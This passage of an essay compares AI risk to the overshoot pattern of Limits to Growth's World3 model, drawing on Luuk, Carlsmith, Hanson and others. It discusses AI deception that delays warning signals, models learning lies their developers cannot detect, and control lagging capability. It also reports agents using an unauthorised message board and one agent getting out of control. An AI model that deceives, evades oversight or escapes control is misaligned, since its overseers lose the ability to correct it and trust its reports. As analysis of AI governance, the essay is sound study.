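| 3 months | 24 months | 64 times |
| 4 months or more | Never | No limit |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a little deception does little harm and that people never catch up once each doubling adds as much delay as the doubling itself takes.

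Responding to a warning signal can also make it less reliable. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to tell only lies that they won't detect. Pests can similarly evolve resistance to a pesticide, but they do so without knowing that anyone is watching.

World3 can represent deception as a longer delay, but only if the delay depends on the load. In World3, people cause all the trouble and nature only responds. World3's original pattern is good enough for AI systems that don't deceive anyone. Nobody yet knows how common serious deception will be.

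### A quantity that nobody can count

The stocks in World3 are physical quantities that change only through inflows and outflows. Ore, for example, leaves the ground only when someone extracts it, and a finite stock that people keep using at a constant or growing rate must run out. Safety, by contrast, has no agreed unit and is not a conserved quantity. A company could multiply its monitoring by copying a program, or lose much of it in a day by dismissing a team.

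The limit also depends on the load in a way that World3's limits don't. A safeguard that can contain one AI model may be useless against the next, whereas a river can break down a ton of sewage whichever factory released it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that theories of governance assume the governors and the governed have comparable minds, and that basic requirements of governance fail when they don't. The same courts and inspectors could then become less effective each year without anything having damaged them.

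A defender of the comparison can reply that World3's accounting is less physical than it looks. It combines many different pollutants into one stock, and its designers guessed how that stock affects lifespan. Parts of the AI problem can also be measured, such as reviewers' hours and the odds of catching sabotage.

That reply addresses the measurement problem, but it doesn't guarantee overshoot. *Limits to Growth* can argue from a finite planet that physical growth has to end somehow. No similar law implies that control must fall behind capability, so an overshoot argument about AI has to rely on evidence about how fast each is growing. The reply to this mismatch is the weakest of the three.

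### Does the danger grow with capability?

The comparison treats capability as the load, which makes sense only if more capable AI is more dangerous. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone does less than people think. His shorthand for an AI system's effect on the world is

IKC + KC + C

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Intelligence appears only multiplied by the other two, so a brilliant system has little effect if it knows nothing useful or can't act. A dull system with the right instructions and access can do a lot of damage. The formula lists the routes to harm but doesn't measure anything.

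Luuk's main argument is that reasoning can suggest what might be true, but experiments have to settle it, and experiments take time. To test this he simulates agents that search a set of ideas, a share *r* of which would work. An agent picks the best idea with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, so each test succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk sets *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The formula gives the following averages.

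| Share of ideas that would work | Tests per success, ordinary agent | Tests per success, superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 times |

The speed-up never exceeds nine times (0.9/0.1), however rare good ideas are. If each test takes a month, even a perfect agent makes at most one discovery a month. In the simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time to finish when a test took one unit, and 902 when a test took 100. Requiring approval for some steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the fast setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

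The cap of nine follows from the numbers Luuk chose. The superintelligent agent did up to 82 times better than one that almost always picked at random, and nobody knows which baseline describes human researchers. The simulated agents also test one idea at a time, whereas an AI company can test thousands in parallel. Luuk answers that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He says the simulation is not a model of real AI systems, and it leaves out competition between developers.

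He also makes an exception for purely digital domains, where a test may take seconds. That exception covers much of what people feared in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was digital, and so is the botnet Amodei worries about. Luuk's argument is stronger for a new weapon that needs laboratory work.

Danger and capability can therefore have different doubling times. Where progress depends on slow experiments, danger probably grows more slowly than METR's time horizon, in which case the 2^(T/d) rule overstates the overshoot. But danger can grow faster than capability if companies give their systems more access as the systems improve, and Luuk says that commercial pressure pushes them to do so. For example, if danger were proportional to capability times access, with capability doubling every four months and access every 12, danger would double every three months.

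### What the comparison adds

The comparison focuses on how fast AI improves relative to how quickly people can respond. Whether a four-month doubling time is fast depends on whether a company can fix the problem in a week or a parliament needs three years. *Limits to Growth* says that the longer a boat takes to turn, the farther ahead its radar must see. By the same reasoning, a law that takes 22 months has to be based on what AI will be able to do when the law takes effect.

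The comparison also separates slowing down from improving safeguards. The book's driver with fogged windows would slow down before the glass cleared. The difference matters because safeguards can speed up growth. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much work on aligning AI brings catastrophic capabilities closer. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give anyone, even if no system escaped control. Suppose safety research cuts the response time from 12 months to nine, but also makes AI so much more useful that its doubling time falls from four months to three. Capability still doubles three times before anyone responds, the same as without the research.

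*Limits to Growth* ends its account of overshoot with a list of remedies, most of which have an AI version.

| Remedy in *Limits to Growth* | AI version |
|---|---|
| Decide to slow growth before the limit forces it | Agreements to pace AI development |
| Get the same output from less energy and material | Get the same benefits from systems with less access and autonomy |
| Conserve and restore the sources and sinks | Keep people who can check AI's work, and train more |
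| Improve signals and speed up reactions | Outside evaluators, incident reports, triggers agreed in advance |
| Prevent erosion | Models with readable reasoning, regular practice without AI |

Anyone who uses the pattern also has to say what would erode, because the claim that AI could get out of hand leaves open whether people could recover. Kulveit and colleagues do this well. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then have less power to change the tax system or anything else. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. Researchers could look for both feedback loops in data on taxes and education.

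Finally, the pattern includes outcomes between safety and ruin. A system can level off, or overshoot its limit and recover, whereas arguments about AI often focus on whether it will kill everyone. Among the worst cases, Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive, and from a permanent loss of human influence, which could come with prosperity. A prosperous loss of influence would look like a success in World3, because the curves for population, food and industry would all look healthy.

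### Two rival patterns

People describe the same worry in at least two other ways. One is a race to a threshold, in which developers neglect safety because a rival might get there first. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that nearly all the careful developers will eventually know that some capable AI systems are prone to seek power, and that others will use them anyway, which would put pressure on the careful developers to do the same.

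The other is the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when someone, the principal, relies on an agent who knows more about the work and wants something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. "Agency loss" is the difference between what the principal intended and what the system does.

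The patterns predict different effects from the same change:

| Change | Overshoot | Race | Principal-agent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer is left, and AI progresses as fast as before | Same danger | Much less danger | Same danger |
| AI progresses half as fast, and people respond as slowly as before | Much less danger | Little change, if all rivals slow equally | Little change |
| People can see everything AI systems do | Less danger, but agreement still takes time | Danger remains | Much less danger |

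The economist Robin Hanson uses the principal-agent pattern to argue against predictions of AI catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that influence-seeking AI systems will become so entrenched that people can't recover when many of them fail together. Hanson replies that this doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. In their models, an agent who can't be watched closely usually takes more than a fair share, which is a steady and limited loss. But these models rarely include agents far more intelligent than their principals, and they generally rely on contracts, courts or competitors to restrain agents. The dispute is over whether those would restrain a very capable AI.

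The events of 2026 give each pattern some support. OpenAI's agents used a message board that the company had not authorised, which fits a principal-agent problem. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors, which fits a race. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents within nine days, yet another agent got out in September. If a lack of information had been the main problem, the quick discovery should have helped more than it did.

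The patterns can also work together, since a race explains why developers don't slow down and an information gap explains why warnings arrive late. They differ most on whether people can recover. In race models the catastrophe is usually final, while in principal-agent models the loss is usually limited. In the overshoot pattern, recovery depends on how much damage is done and how quickly people can repair it.
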